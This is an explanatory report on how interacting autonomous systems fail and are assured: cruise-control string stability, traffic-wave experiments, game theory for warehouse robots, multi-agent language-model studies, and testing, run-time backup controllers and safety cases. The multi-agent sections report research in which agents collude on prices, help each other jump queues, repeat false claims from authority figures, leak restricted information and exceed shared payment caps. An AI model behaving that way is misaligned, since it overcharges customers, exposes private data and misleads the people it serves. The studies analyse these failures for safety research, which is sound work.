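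These findings come from fitted models, but the researchers also checked one with real cars. Seven cars of the same model followed a leader at 50 miles per hour, all on the shortest setting. The leader slowed by 6 miles per hour, and each car behind it braked harder than the one in front. The dip grew by an average factor of about 1.23 per car, reaching 25 miles per hour by the last one. That car fell below the minimum speed for its cruise control, which handed control back to the driver. The fitted model had predicted a smaller dip.

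A string-unstable car may amplify disturbances only at some frequencies. In tests of a 2015 electric car, Gunter, Janssen and colleagues found that moderately long lines of cars could still damp some disturbances (*Model based string stability of adaptive cruise control systems using field data*, 2019).

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested ten cars from seven brands in Hungary in October 2019. On a nearly flat circular track, a robot car led the line at 30 or 40 kilometres per hour and braked at planned moments. Ciuffo, Mattas and colleagues (2021), in *Requiem on the positive effects of commercial adaptive cruise control*, report that the result depended on the gap setting:

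| Gap setting | Typical change in the disturbance from the first following car to the last |
|---|---|
| Short | More than doubled |
| Medium | Roughly constant |
| Long | Fell by almost half |

On a second track with hills and bends, the leader tried to hold a steady speed and the road caused the disturbances. These disturbances typically grew along the line at every setting, though less with long gaps. In one run with short gaps, the first car slowed to 26 kilometres per hour and the last to almost 10. The slopes make this a less clean test of string stability, because they affect every car directly as well as through the car ahead, but they also make it more like driving on a real road.

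Ciuffo and colleagues' claim that their results "leave no doubts" is too strong for long gaps, which worked well on the flat track. But other tests also found instability. They cite a drive of almost 500 kilometres on public roads with seven cars, and a test of five cars on a Swedish track. AA4CC (2019), a group at the Czech Technical University, found string instability in a line of cars that volunteers had brought to an airfield.

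Requiring longer gaps would reduce the instability, but fewer cars would fit on the road. On the flat track, traffic flow was about the same as with human drivers, around 2,000 cars an hour, only at the short setting. But after cars slowed by 20 kilometres per hour, the flow with short gaps fell by 407 cars an hour, to about the same level as with medium gaps. Ciuffo and colleagues recommend making string stability a legal requirement. They also cite tests in which cars that exchanged data by radio avoided the instability.

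In a later test, in November 2023, researchers from the same centre drove three cars with advanced driver assistance about 3,000 kilometres in Germany. In *Stability Issues in Adaptive Cruise Control System and Traffic Implication*, Donà, Mattas and colleagues (2024) report a more basic problem: one car's speed never settled, even when the car ahead held a constant speed. It kept swinging about 0.9 metres per second above and below the average, with one full swing every 27 seconds. This raised the car's estimated fuel use by only about 1 per cent. But when the researchers gave the leader of a simulated 20-car line the same swing, the typical acceleration in the line more than doubled. Real cars may ignore some small changes that the simulated cars reacted to, but in the road test the car behind did fail to damp the swing.

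These findings don't show that adaptive cruise control makes traffic worse than human drivers do. Gunter and colleagues left that comparison for later work, and human drivers are also string unstable, meaning that a change in one car's speed grows as it passes back through the cars behind.

### One car can calm a traffic wave

A car can amplify a disturbance or absorb it, depending on its control rule. Stern, Cui and colleagues (2017), in *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles*, tested this with 21 or 22 cars on a 260-metre circular track. They told the drivers to follow the car ahead and close any gaps. Stop-and-go waves appeared within three minutes in every experiment, without a bottleneck or a lane change. The researchers then changed how one car drove.

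In experiment A, a program held that car at a chosen speed unless it had to slow down for safety. In B, a trained driver did the same by hand. In C, a program worked out the right speed from the car's own recent speeds. The table compares the best period of control with the period just after the waves started.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variation in speed (standard deviation) | −80.8% | −49.5% | −54.7% |
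| Fuel use | −42.5% | −22.1% | −28.1% |
| Hard braking | −98.6% | −76.2% | −74.4% |
| Cars per hour | +14.1% | +9.8% | −2.5% |

Choosing the best period makes the results look somewhat better, and each experiment lasted ten minutes at most. But in experiments A and B, the waves returned when the car went back to ordinary driving, which is good evidence that its behaviour had suppressed them. Experiment B worked without automation, so the driving rule mattered more than whether a machine carried it out.

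The small-gain theorem helps explain the result. The cars on a circular track form a loop, so a disturbance eventually comes back to the car that started it. If 20 human drivers each amplify a wave by a factor of 1.1, together they amplify it by about 6.7. The theorem still guarantees stability if the remaining car passes on less than 15 per cent of the variation ahead of it. In experiment A, when the controlled car drove at 7.5 metres per second, it matched the average speed of the traffic and hardly had to slow down, so it passed on very little. At 8 metres per second, it kept catching up with the car ahead and braking, and a wave returned.

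Traffic is harder to smooth on a motorway because drivers can change lanes and nobody knows the smooth speed in advance. In November 2022, the CIRCLES consortium, a group of universities, put 100 specially equipped cars into rush-hour traffic on Interstate 24 near Nashville for five days. Vanderbilt University's *Circles Consortium concluded 5-day open-track study using I-24 Motion Testbed* describes them all as Nissan Rogues. The project's own paper, *Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024), refers to a mixed fleet, and at least one of the cars was a Toyota.

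Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues (2023) analysed that Toyota's drive through one wave in *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers*. Its program had no information about the traffic further ahead. It aimed for roughly the average speed of the car in front over the length of a wave, and always gave priority to avoiding a collision. Roadside cameras tracked every vehicle. The variance in speed was 52 per cent lower among cars up to 400 metres behind the Toyota than among those up to 1,400 metres ahead of it. The circular-track table uses standard deviation, which is the square root of variance, and by that measure the reduction is about 31 per cent.

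The effect weakened beyond about 600 metres. Over the 1,400 metres behind the car, the variance was 5 per cent higher than over the 1,400 metres ahead. If congested traffic has 50 cars per kilometre in each lane, one controlled car every 600 metres is about one car in 30. Hayat and colleagues had expected controlled cars to make up 1 to 3 per cent of the traffic, so an effect with this range might require slightly more than that.

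The traffic ahead of a car is also not a proper control for the traffic behind it, because the two may differ for other reasons. The wave did continue in a lane without a controlled car, which supports the researchers' explanation. But observing one car in one wave can't show what all 100 cars achieved together, or whether drivers would keep moving into the gaps if such cars were common.

### What other autonomous systems lack

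String stability is probably the clearest example of a theory that works for a whole system. An engineer can measure how one car reacts, without seeing its software, and predict how a line of such cars will behave. For a line of different cars, she multiplies their amplification factors at each frequency. If every car's factor is at most 1, another car that meets this limit can join without a new analysis. After a software update, she needs to retest only the updated car.

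However, the theory covers only string stability, and a string-stable line of cars can still be driving towards a closed bridge. The theory also works best for small disturbances, because cars behave differently when they brake hard or when the cruise control switches off.

Stability analysis requires machines whose behaviour engineers can describe with equations that stay the same for long enough to be useful. Even a hybrid car didn't fit Gunter and colleagues' model well, because it braked much more strongly than it accelerated. A robot that learns from each day's work may react more or less strongly to the same input afterwards.

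The gain, which is how much a machine amplifies or reduces a disturbance, must also be measurable. Speed has an obvious scale, but language-model agents exchange text, which doesn't. If one agent changes "ship the order today" to "ship the order today if possible", it isn't clear how large that disturbance is, or how to tell whether the next agent has amplified it.

Finally, the analyst has to know which machine reacts to which. In a single lane this is obvious, and it changes only when a car joins or leaves. But Hayat and colleagues list lane changes among the main difficulties of controlling real traffic, and four driverless cars at a junction may never have encountered one another before. Even when the connections stay fixed, a robot that learns to exploit its neighbour's caution will change how it reacts, so the analyst can no longer rely on last week's gain.

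## What happens when the interacting parts pursue goals of their own?

Stability calculations take each machine's reactions as given, but a robot that chooses its reactions to serve a goal may change them as soon as its neighbours behave differently. *Game theory*, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, derives behaviour from what each party gains or loses under every combination of choices. A robot's goal can simply be a score that its program is designed to maximise, so the theory can apply to machines without wishes or feelings.

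### Two robots at one aisle

Suppose the warehouse has no scheduler, and robots A and B arrive at opposite ends of the aisle at the same moment. Each must choose to go or wait before it can see what the other is doing. The table gives the scores for each outcome, with A's score first.

| | B goes | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| A goes | −10, −10 | 2, 1 |
| A waits | 1, 2 | 0, 0 |

A robot that waits while the other goes still scores 1, because the aisle will soon be free.

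In a *Nash equilibrium*, no party can improve its own score by changing only its own choice. One equilibrium here is that A goes and B waits. If B went too, B's score would fall from 1 to −10, and if A waited too, A's score would fall from 2 to 0. The other equilibrium is that B goes and A waits. Each robot scores higher in the equilibrium where it goes first, and the table doesn't determine which of the two will happen.

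The robots can also choose at random. If B goes with probability *p*, A's average score is −10*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 − 12*p* for going and *p* for waiting. A has no reason to prefer either choice only if these are equal:

2 − 12*p* = *p*, so *p* = 2/13, or about 15 per cent.

The same calculation applies to B. In this *mixed equilibrium*, both robots go and collide in (2/13)² = 4/169 of meetings, or about 2.4 per cent. Both wait in (11/13)² = 121/169 of meetings, or about 72 per cent. Exactly one robot crosses in the remaining 26 per cent. Each robot scores 0.15 on average, about a tenth of the 1.5 it would average if they took turns, yet neither can do better by changing only its own behaviour.

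Robots that meet every day would probably settle into one of the other two equilibria, with the same robot always giving way. The mixed equilibrium better describes a large fleet with identical software, where nothing determines which robot should wait.

The calculation can also show how a safety improvement affects the whole. If the owner fits soft bumpers that halve the damage to each robot in a collision from 10 to 5, the equilibrium probability of going rises from 2/13 to 1/4, and the robots collide in 6.25 per cent of meetings. The average damage to each robot per meeting rises from 0.24 to 0.31. An engineer who tested the bumper alone would see only that it halves the damage per collision. This result depends on the robots adjusting fully to the new scores, which real ones might not do, but it is a good reason to recheck their behaviour after fitting the bumpers.

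### A light that both robots can see

The owner can do much better by installing a light that shows "A" or "B" at random at both ends of the aisle. Suppose B always obeys the light. When the light shows "A", robot A scores 2 by going and 0 by waiting. When it shows "B", A scores 1 by waiting and −10 by going. A therefore does best by obeying, and so does B if A obeys. The robots no longer collide or stall, and each scores 1.5 on average. The mathematician Robert Aumann introduced this idea, called *correlated equilibrium*, in 1974.

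The warehouse scheduler can serve the same role by radio. Its signal doesn't have to be able to force a robot to stop, but both robots have to follow the same signal. Two planes collided over Überlingen after one crew followed TCAS, the onboard collision-avoidance system, and the other followed the air traffic controller.

The argument for the light relies on three assumptions that may not hold in practice:

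- **The scores are known.** Robot B's owner may keep its scoring secret. If it scores waiting for another robot at −15, B will go even when the light shows "A", because a collision costs it only 10.
- **The players are fixed.** A third robot requires a new table with eight outcomes instead of four. For 200 robots, a full table would have about 1.6 × 10<sup>60</sup> outcomes, so an analyst would have to find some simplifying pattern.
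- **There is a way to pick an equilibrium.** The theory identifies stable combinations of choices but doesn't say which will occur. The light solves this problem only if somebody has the authority to install it and both owners program their robots to obey it.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

In a 2025 report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Lewis Hammond and colleagues sorted the ways groups of AI agents can fail into three types. In *miscoordination*, agents have compatible goals but fail to achieve them, as when both robots wait. In *conflict*, their goals clash, so a robot might block the aisle to delay a competitor's deliveries. In *collusion*, agents cooperate when they shouldn't, at somebody else's expense.

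Programs can collude without exchanging secret messages. Suppose two delivery firms let programs set their prices. Each firm earns 10 a day if both prices are high. If one program undercuts the other, its firm earns 18 that day, but the other program then cuts its price too, and both firms earn 5 a day from then on. Let *q* be the probability that the competition continues for another day. A firm's expected total earnings are 10/(1 − *q*) if its program keeps the price high, and 18 + 5*q*/(1 − *q*) if it undercuts. Keeping the price high earns more if *q* is above 8/13, or about 62 per cent. Customers then overpay, although each program only tries to maximise its own firm's earnings.

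Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, report that agents built on language models can do something similar. They simulated 15 kinds of group failure and repeated each experiment several times, changing only features of the interaction such as incentives or who could talk to whom. Sellers with no explicit way to coordinate sometimes began keeping prices high. In another simulation, agents competed for cheap computing time and could pay a fee to secure a place in the queue. Two agents sometimes helped each other to the front while others waited. Warnings to behave fairly often failed to stop such behaviour when it still benefited the agents and nothing in the environment enforced the rule.

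Other failures in the study involved no selfish behaviour. Groups followed a majority or a supposed authority against better evidence. Agents with fixed roles kept following outdated instructions when they should have asked for clarification. They followed clear instructions and adapted when instructions were very vague, but did worst when instructions were moderately ambiguous, because their attempts to adapt clashed with their assigned roles.

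Huang and colleagues describe these failures as frequent and spontaneous. Nobody told the agents to collude, but the researchers designed each simulation to make a particular failure possible. The experiments are therefore good evidence that such failures can happen, but weak evidence of how often they happen in ordinary use.

Sorting failures into types doesn't explain what causes them. *Agentic Microphysics* (Pierucci, Prandi and colleagues, 2026) points out that a taxonomy can't show whether a risk appears only above a certain group size, whether it depends on agents deciding one after another, or whether a small change in the rules would prevent it. To answer such questions, researchers have to change one feature of a group at a time.

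### Changing only how the agents work together

Bajaj, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology*, kept the same four agents and changed the order in which they spoke. There are 24 possible orders. The agents, in the roles of regulator, data scientist, risk manager and consumer advocate, judged 5,760 invented loan applications. Each agent read the application and everything the earlier agents had written, and the last one made the decision.

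| Model | Orders tested | Lowest approval rate | Highest approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 24 | 36.4% | 95.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 71.5% | 93.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 8 | 71.5% | 93.0% |

The number before the "B" is the model's size in billions of parameters, the values that training adjusts. For the smallest model, changing only the order moved the approval rate across a range of 59 percentage points. With so many applications, chance would typically move a rate by only about half a point. The exact ranges are less certain because the table uses the full results in the paper's appendix, while the main text gives narrower ranges.

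In Bajaj and colleagues' results, the range shrinks from 59 points to about 22 as models get larger, although they argue that larger models make such problems worse. Agreement between the agents does increase with model size. Agents built on the small model agreed about 90 per cent of the time and corrected 20 per cent of errors, while those built on the large models agreed more than 99.9 per cent of the time and corrected almost none.

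If later agents almost always agree with the first, the group's decision is essentially the first agent's, and the other three add cost but hardly any checking. Since the first agent sees only the application, changing which role goes first should then change the approval rate by as much as the roles' rates differ when each works alone. But Bajaj and colleagues write that the roles' approval rates are much closer together when they work alone. For the large models, this is hard to reconcile with near-total agreement.

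The researchers also had the four agents assess each application independently, with a fifth acting as judge. This removed the effect of order, but the small model now approved 98.3 per cent of applications, including about 95 per cent of those with low credit scores. The 70B model still distinguished between applicants, approving about 75 per cent with low scores and 90 per cent with high ones. This result depended on both the arrangement and the model, although the paper's full title says that safety and fairness depend on how agents interact, "Not on Model Scale or Alignment".

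Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested stronger models and a wider range of tasks. They compared single agents with four kinds of team. In an *independent* team, agents work alone and a program joins their answers without comparing them. In a *centralised* team, a leader divides the work and checks the results. In a *decentralised* team, the agents debate as equals, and a *hybrid* team combines a leader with some direct discussion. They tested 260 combinations of team, model and task set, using nine models that included GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Teams and single agents had the same limit on total steps.

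Teams helped most with financial analysis, where single agents succeeded 34.9 per cent of the time and centralised teams 63.1 per cent. One agent could study company filings while another read the news. In a planning task based on the game *Minecraft*, however, single agents succeeded 56.8 per cent of the time and independent teams only 17.0 per cent. A single agent could make a wall by looking up the recipe, moving the materials and crafting it. A centralised team assigned the recipe to one agent and the inventory to another, although the lookup took no time and every agent could already see the inventory. On average across all tasks, teams did about as well as single agents.

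Kim and colleagues also estimated how errors grow in each kind of team:

| Team | Overhead compared with a single agent | Error amplification |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 58% | 17.2 |
| Decentralised | 263% | 7.8 |
| Hybrid | 515% | 5.1 |
| Centralised | 285% | 4.4 |

The figure of 17.2 estimates how much extra work coordination failures cause, based on the text the agents produce. It does not mean that independent teams give 17 times as many wrong answers. Independent teams failed 63.0 per cent of tasks on average, only about 1.2 times the 53.4 per cent that single agents failed. Once the researchers took efficiency and other measures into account, error amplification had no statistically significant effect on success.

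They also built a formula to predict which arrangement would work best. It chose correctly for 87 per cent of the combinations held back for testing, compared with 54 per cent for a rule based only on the model's capability. This is useful to an engineer who has to choose a team. The formula was worse at predicting the success rate, explaining about 37 per cent of the variation. A simpler formula that used only the model's capability, the number of tools and the number of agents explained 36 per cent, so measuring how the agents coordinated added very little.

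### Is the group more than its members?

A team can succeed because one member is good or because several members make independent attempts, so success alone does not show that the team is more than the sum of its parts. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) recommends information decomposition as a more precise test, which Riedl (2025) applied to groups of language-model agents in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*.

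The test uses *mutual information*, *I*(*X*; *Y*), the number of bits by which knowing *X* reduces uncertainty about *Y*. *Synergy* is information that several things provide together but not separately. McCullough's two machines have one bit of synergy, because they leak the users' secret only when an outsider hears both announcements.

One of Riedl's measures is

*S* = *I*(*V*<sub>now</sub>; *V*<sub>next</sub>) − Σ *I*(*X*<sub>*k*,now</sub>; *V*<sub>next</sub>),

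where *V* describes the group and *X*<sub>*k*</sub> describes member *k*. If *S* is positive, the group's present state predicts its next state better than the members' separate predictions added together.

Suppose two robots each park in either a north or a south bay every night. They share a bay every second night, but each robot's bay is otherwise random. Let *V* be whether they share a bay. Tonight's *V* fully predicts tomorrow's, which is 1 bit, but neither robot's position alone helps predict it, so *S* = 1 − 0 = 1. Now suppose the robots always park together and switch bays every night, and let *V* be the bay they use. Tonight's *V* again fully predicts tomorrow's, but so does each robot's position, so *S* = 1 − 2 = −1. A perfectly coordinated group can therefore score below zero when its members all behave alike.

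Riedl tested groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents on a guessing game. Each agent names a whole number, and the ten numbers have to add up to a hidden target. The agents can't see one another's guesses, don't know how many others there are, and learn only whether the total was too high or too low. If the target is 254, ten agents that react alike, and so guess the same number, can never hit it, because their total is a multiple of ten. They could hit it if six guessed 25 and four guessed 26.

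In the control condition, agents received only the rules of the game. In the second, each agent also received a persona with details such as a name, a job and a personality. In the third, each agent received the rules, a persona and an instruction to think about what the others might do. Riedl ran 200 groups in each condition. To find out how high the scores could be by chance, he compared them with scores from shuffled data, in which he had broken the links between agents or between rounds.

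About 3.5 per cent of individual groups had a statistically significant *S* at the 5 per cent level, no more than chance would produce. But when Riedl combined the results, he found very strong evidence of synergy in all three conditions, including the control. Combining many groups can reveal an effect too small to detect in any one of them, but it can also magnify a small bias that the method introduces in every group. Riedl repeated the analysis with several corrections for such bias and still found synergy.

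The instruction to think about others changed how the groups coordinated. Riedl measured how much information the guesses of three agents together gave about the group's next error. This was about zero in the other two conditions but clearly positive with the instruction. The guesses of the best pair predicted the error about as well as those of all three, so the agents seem to have aligned with one another without forming a more complicated pattern. Agents given the instruction also took on more distinct roles.

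None of this made the groups significantly more successful. Neither synergy nor *redundancy*, the information that members share, predicted success alone. Groups did better when they had both, which fits the game because agents have to pursue the same total while making different guesses. Riedl acknowledges that he tested only one task and that synergy is hard to estimate from short games. The measure also doesn't distinguish good coordination from bad, so programs that collude on prices might score as highly as robots that avoid collisions.

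### Do the results hold for current models?

The Llama and Qwen models that Bajaj and colleagues tested date from 2024, and the small one is far weaker than the models companies now use for demanding work, so the range of 59 points is a poor guide to how much order matters in a current system. Riedl's results also varied with the model. Llama 3.1 8B mostly failed to coordinate, and larger models did much better. But Qwen3, a model trained to reason at length, sometimes got stuck reasoning endlessly about the group's feedback.

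In *EAIR*, Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro, in five simulated office workflows. In one workflow, five customer-service agents could each pay compensation up to their own limit, but a shared cap applied to the total for each customer. If, for example, each agent may pay $15 and the cap is $40, three agents can together exceed the cap while each stays within its own limit.

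| What went wrong | Runs in which it happened |
|---|---|
| Total compensation exceeded the shared cap | 47 of 60 |
| Restricted information reached someone without permission | 70 of 90 |
| A contract review bypassed the reviewer who had the necessary policy evidence | 149 of 240 |
| A customer received wrong information about whether a discount had approval | 38 of 150 |

All ten models showed each of these four failures at least once. In the fifth workflow, agents investigated an incident after someone had wrongly blamed a supplier. The agents repeated the false claim in 1.7 per cent of runs when it came from an intern, and in 20 per cent when it came from a vice-president with power over them.

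GPT-5.6 Terra exceeded the cap in only two of six runs but let restricted information through in six of nine, so these failures are not limited to small or old models. No model was safest in all five workflows, and a model's rank in one poorly predicted its rank in another. Engineers therefore can't assume that failure rates for one model or task apply to another. The rates may also be higher than in ordinary offices because Ma and colleagues built their simulations to expose these risks.

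The benefit of adding agents may also shrink as models improve. Kim and colleagues found that teams of agents tended to lose their advantage once a single agent succeeded on more than about 45 per cent of tasks. If that still holds, a company that upgrades its model may do better with fewer agents. The company would have to test this on its own work, because the threshold comes from older models and only six sets of tasks.

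### Unsafe groups or badly designed ones?

Bajaj and colleagues argue that making each agent safe doesn't make the group safe, and logically they are right. In the aisle game, neither robot can improve its own behaviour, but they collide or stall in most of their meetings. McCullough's machines show that the same is true of secrecy.

A sceptic could reply that many of the reported failures come from poor design of a single pipeline, a fixed series of steps that one company controls. Some of the experiments support this. A loan process is badly designed if three agents copy the first, and a team can't correct its answers if it never compares them. The compensation system let agents pay customers without first checking the total.

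The individual agents were also partly at fault in some of these cases. The customer-service agents could look up earlier payments, but did so less often under pressure to perform. The agents that released restricted information could have asked what the person was allowed to see, as a careful employee probably would have, but none did in 90 runs. These failures are therefore weaker evidence than the aisle game that safe agents make unsafe groups.

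Ma and colleagues tested whether better design helps. One AI agent examined records of the failed runs, a second changed the workflow and a third reviewed the changes. One repair made the workflow carry the requester's permissions with the request, so that a later agent couldn't ignore them. Another made the workflow check the evidence independently before making an official record. After the repairs, the original failures occurred in only 3 of 100 new runs, and the agents still completed most of their work.

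This is encouraging, but the researchers used a single model for the new runs and only 20 runs for each repair. By the same reasoning as for miles driven without a death, even a workflow with no failures in 20 runs could have a failure rate as high as 14 per cent. The repairs worked well against known failures, but new audits of the repaired workflows produced 30 further findings: 14 related risks, 14 operational failures and 2 unconfirmed leads.

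When one company controls the whole pipeline, the sceptic's view is more useful because it leads to easy repairs. But those repairs came from studying how the agents interacted, and testing each agent alone would not have led to them. Both views therefore imply that someone has to analyse the group. The two views differ more in practice when nobody can repair the group.

### When the agents belong to different organisations

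*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) sets out a framework for this problem that divides groups of agents into three tiers by how much common governance they have. The Gradient Institute, a research organisation, prepared it for the Australian government.

Under *singular governance*, one organisation governs every agent. It can add a shared record of payments, change the order in which agents speak, or shut the system down. The repairs by Ma and colleagues fall into this category, as do the rules that Doshi and colleagues derived with STPA for a tool-using calendar agent.

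Under *federated governance*, several organisations put agents into a shared environment with agreed rules. The warehouse is in this tier if the firm that leases out robot B has agreed to obey the scheduler. The owner can exclude B for breaking the rules but can't rewrite its software, just as the exchange in 2010 could pause trading but couldn't change the trading programs. Differences in incentives matter more in this tier, because the firm may profit from a rule that delays robot A.

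In *open environments*, agents meet through public infrastructure without a central authority. An agent that buys goods online may deal with agents run by unknown sellers, and no owner can inspect or correct the whole group. Reid and colleagues argue that, from one tier to the next, the available controls move further beyond each organisation's reach and towards shared frameworks, public infrastructure and collective action. For each risk, they identify who can act, and where nobody can, they describe the gap for policymakers.

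The framework can help a company recognise when redesigning its own agents won't be enough. It doesn't predict how a group will behave, and Reid and colleagues present only some of the risks. One gap they identify is the lack of standards for agents' identities. If a marketplace limits each company to one bid, it has to know which agents work for the same company. Otherwise, a company could get around the limit by sending ten agents under different names.

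## How is a whole autonomous system tested and judged safe today?

Companies are putting robots and driverless cars into service using several partial methods, without a theory of the whole system. Engineers test the system in simulation and in the real world, add a simple backup controller for situations the tests missed, and write an argument that it is safe enough. In many industries a regulator then decides whether to accept the argument.

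### Choosing what to simulate

A *scenario* describes a situation and how it develops, such as another car cutting in ahead of the car under test. Engineers take scenarios from accident reports, recorded traffic and hazard analyses such as STPA. They then vary details such as the gap between the cars, their speeds and how wet the road is.

Suppose a cut-in has six such details and the engineer tries ten values of each. That makes a million versions. At 30 seconds per run, a thousand computers would finish them in about eight hours. Adding a second driverless car with six details of its own makes a trillion versions, and the same computers would need about 950 years.

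*A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Ellis, Wigness and Fiondella, 2023) lists choosing relevant tests among the difficulties of assuring systems that learn, because there are so many possible situations. Engineers therefore use programs that search for dangerous scenarios, changing the scenario after each run to bring the cars closer to a crash.

A search can find failures but doesn't show how often they would happen on the road. Weighting the results can help estimate that. In 2023 Shuo Feng, Henry Liu and colleagues reported in *Nature* that they could evaluate a driving program 1,000 to 100,000 times faster by training the simulated cars around it to behave dangerously more often. Each crash then counts for less, so if sudden cut-ins are 1,000 times as common in the simulation as on the road, a crash that follows one counts as a thousandth of a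 crash. Engineers still have to know how common cut-ins are on real roads, and cut-ins may become more common once human drivers learn that driverless cars always give way.

Engineers check a simulator's realism by running the same scenario in simulation and on a test track and comparing the results. But this usually tests only the effects somebody thought to measure. A warehouse simulator might reproduce each robot's braking to the centimetre and still treat the radio delay as a constant half second. The collision caused by overloaded radio traffic could then never happen in the simulator, even in a billion runs.

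UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that the United Nations' new rules include criteria for the credibility of virtual tests. A proposal from June 2026, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would also require manufacturers to document each simulation tool's scope and limits. This would help outside reviewers examine interactions, since they could see that the simulated radio delay was constant and ask why.

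### Covering every pair with few tests

Making a simulation more realistic doesn't reduce the number of combinations of parts to test. A vehicle with 20 subsystems, each running one of three software versions, has 3<sup>20</sup> (about 3.5 billion) possible configurations. At one minute per test, testing them all would take about 6,600 years.

*Combinatorial testing* covers every pair of settings, or every group of three or four, instead of every complete configuration. This takes far fewer tests because each one covers many pairs at once. Four tests are enough for three settings in the warehouse:

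| Test | Robot A's software | Robot B's software | Radio network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Old | Old | Quiet |
| 2 | Old | New | Busy |
| 3 | New | Old | Busy |
| 4 | New | New | Quiet |

Any two columns contain all four possible pairs, although there are eight complete combinations. The reduction in tests grows with the size of the system. The 20 subsystems form 190 pairs, and each pair has nine combinations of versions, which makes 1,710 combinations to cover. One test covers 190 of them, so the engineer needs at least nine tests. The real number is higher because tests overlap, but researchers have found sets of fewer than 20 tests that cover all 1,710 combinations. The engineer can repeat such a set in an afternoon after an update.

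However, none of the four warehouse tests has both robots running the new software on a busy network. Suppose the new software resends delayed messages, and the radio overloads only when both robots do this on a busy network. The system would then pass all four tests and still fail in use.

Whether testing pairs is enough therefore depends on how many conditions must combine to trigger a real failure. Richard Kuhn, Dolores Wallace and Albert Gallo published the best-known evidence in 2004. For four kinds of software, the table shows the share of failures that needed no more than one, two or three conditions, and the most conditions that any failure needed.

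| Software | One | Up to two | Up to three | Largest number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | 66% | 97% | 99% | 4 |
| Web browser | 29% | 76% | 95% | 6 |
| Web server | 42% | 70% | 89% | 6 |
| NASA database | 68% | 93% | 98% | 4 |

This is a good reason to test triples as well as pairs where practical. But the figures cover only failures that somebody noticed and explained, and a failure that needs eight conditions is rarer and harder to explain. The figures also come from conventional software, whereas an image-recognition network has thousands of inputs, none of which is a setting in this sense.

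Combinatorial testing also can't include a factor that nobody listed. Before the San Francisco power cut, a tester could have covered every pair of car-software and traffic-light states and still left out the number of cars waiting for a remote worker.

### A trusted controller in reserve

Engineers use *run-time assurance* to protect against failures that testing misses. While the system is running, a monitor watches the complicated program and hands control to a simple, trusted one when necessary. Rueß and Burton's conventional controller, which overrides learned software, is an example. The computer scientist Lui Sha developed a well-known version called the Simplex architecture.

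The switching rule depends on the set of states from which the backup controller can still keep the system safe. Call this set *R*. At regular intervals, the monitor looks at the command *u* that the complicated program wants to give in the present state *x*. It lets the command through only if

Reach(*x*, *u*, *T*) ⊆ *R*,

where Reach is the set of all states the system could be in by the time of the next check, *T* seconds later. Otherwise the backup takes over. If the system starts in *R*, it stays there, because every command either keeps it in *R* until the next check or gives way to a controller that does.

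Suppose robot A drives towards a wall. Its top speed is 2 metres per second, its backup controller slows it at 2 metres per second squared, and its monitor checks the distance to the wall ten times a second. The robot can travel 0.2 metres before the next check and then needs 1 metre to stop, so the backup has to take over once the wall is less than 1.2 metres away. If the sensors and brakes work, the robot won't hit the wall however bad its learned program is.

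This approach has a good record in some settings. US Air Force F-16 fighters carry a system that takes over from the pilot and pulls up when the aircraft is about to hit the ground, and the Air Force credits it with saving more than ten pilots. But the ground, like the wall, doesn't move. If robot B is heading towards robot A and doesn't brake, it will hit A even if A has stopped. A's monitor has to assume that B will also stop in time, and A's owner can't check this if B's owner keeps B's software secret.

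A backup must also be independent of the program it protects against. If both rely on the same camera, a dirty lens can blind both. In September 2024, six British regulatory and assurance bodies discussed what evidence they expect for autonomous inspection robots. According to Abeywickrama, Wheeler and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics*, the expected evidence includes tests showing that the AI and the safety system are independent, and a safety case that covers fallback modes as well as normal operation.

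Fallback modes matter more in a large fleet. Suppose a warehouse has 200 robots, and each one's backup stops it for three minutes about once every 100 hours. If these stops are independent, two or more robots are stopped at once only about 0.5 per cent of the time. After months of operation, the owner could conclude that the stops are harmless. But if every monitor also stops its robot when the radio fails, one radio failure stops all 200, including any that are blocking the fire exit.

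When the radio returns, 200 robots may request routes from the scheduler in the same second, which could overload the radio and make them all stop again. The engineer could have each robot wait a random time before sending its request, and have robots leave the aisles before they stop. She would probably not think of either measure if she tested the backup on only one robot, because stopping immediately and restarting immediately are both sensible for a single robot.

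### Building a safety case

A safety case brings all this evidence together in one argument. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual structure, which consists of claims, the evidence for them, and arguments that explain why the evidence or smaller claims justify a larger claim.

A safety case for the warehouse might start with the claim that two robots and a supervisor can work there with an acceptably low risk of injury. The engineer divides it into smaller claims:

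- The robots will not collide in the aisle. The evidence is the contract proof and a test with delayed messages.
- A robot will stop before it reaches a worker. The evidence is a set of braking tests and measurements of the camera's error rate.
- The supervisor can halt everything if these protections fail. The evidence is a record of how quickly she reacted in drills.

Each of these claims could be true while the main claim is false, because the list might leave out a hazard. The engineer also has to argue that the list is complete, and she uses most of what she knows about interactions to do so. Completeness is usually the hardest part to support with evidence. Nobody can test for hazards that nobody has thought of, so the argument tends to rest on the quality of the hazard analysis.

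Learned components weaken other parts of the argument too. Lee and colleagues write that traditional safety cases rely on predictable components and hazards that engineers can identify systematically, whereas developers discover many of an AI model's abilities only after training. If the warehouse uses another company's language model to plan routes, that company may update the model without telling the warehouse's owner, and the safety case would then no longer describe the system in use.

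### What happens to the neighbours?

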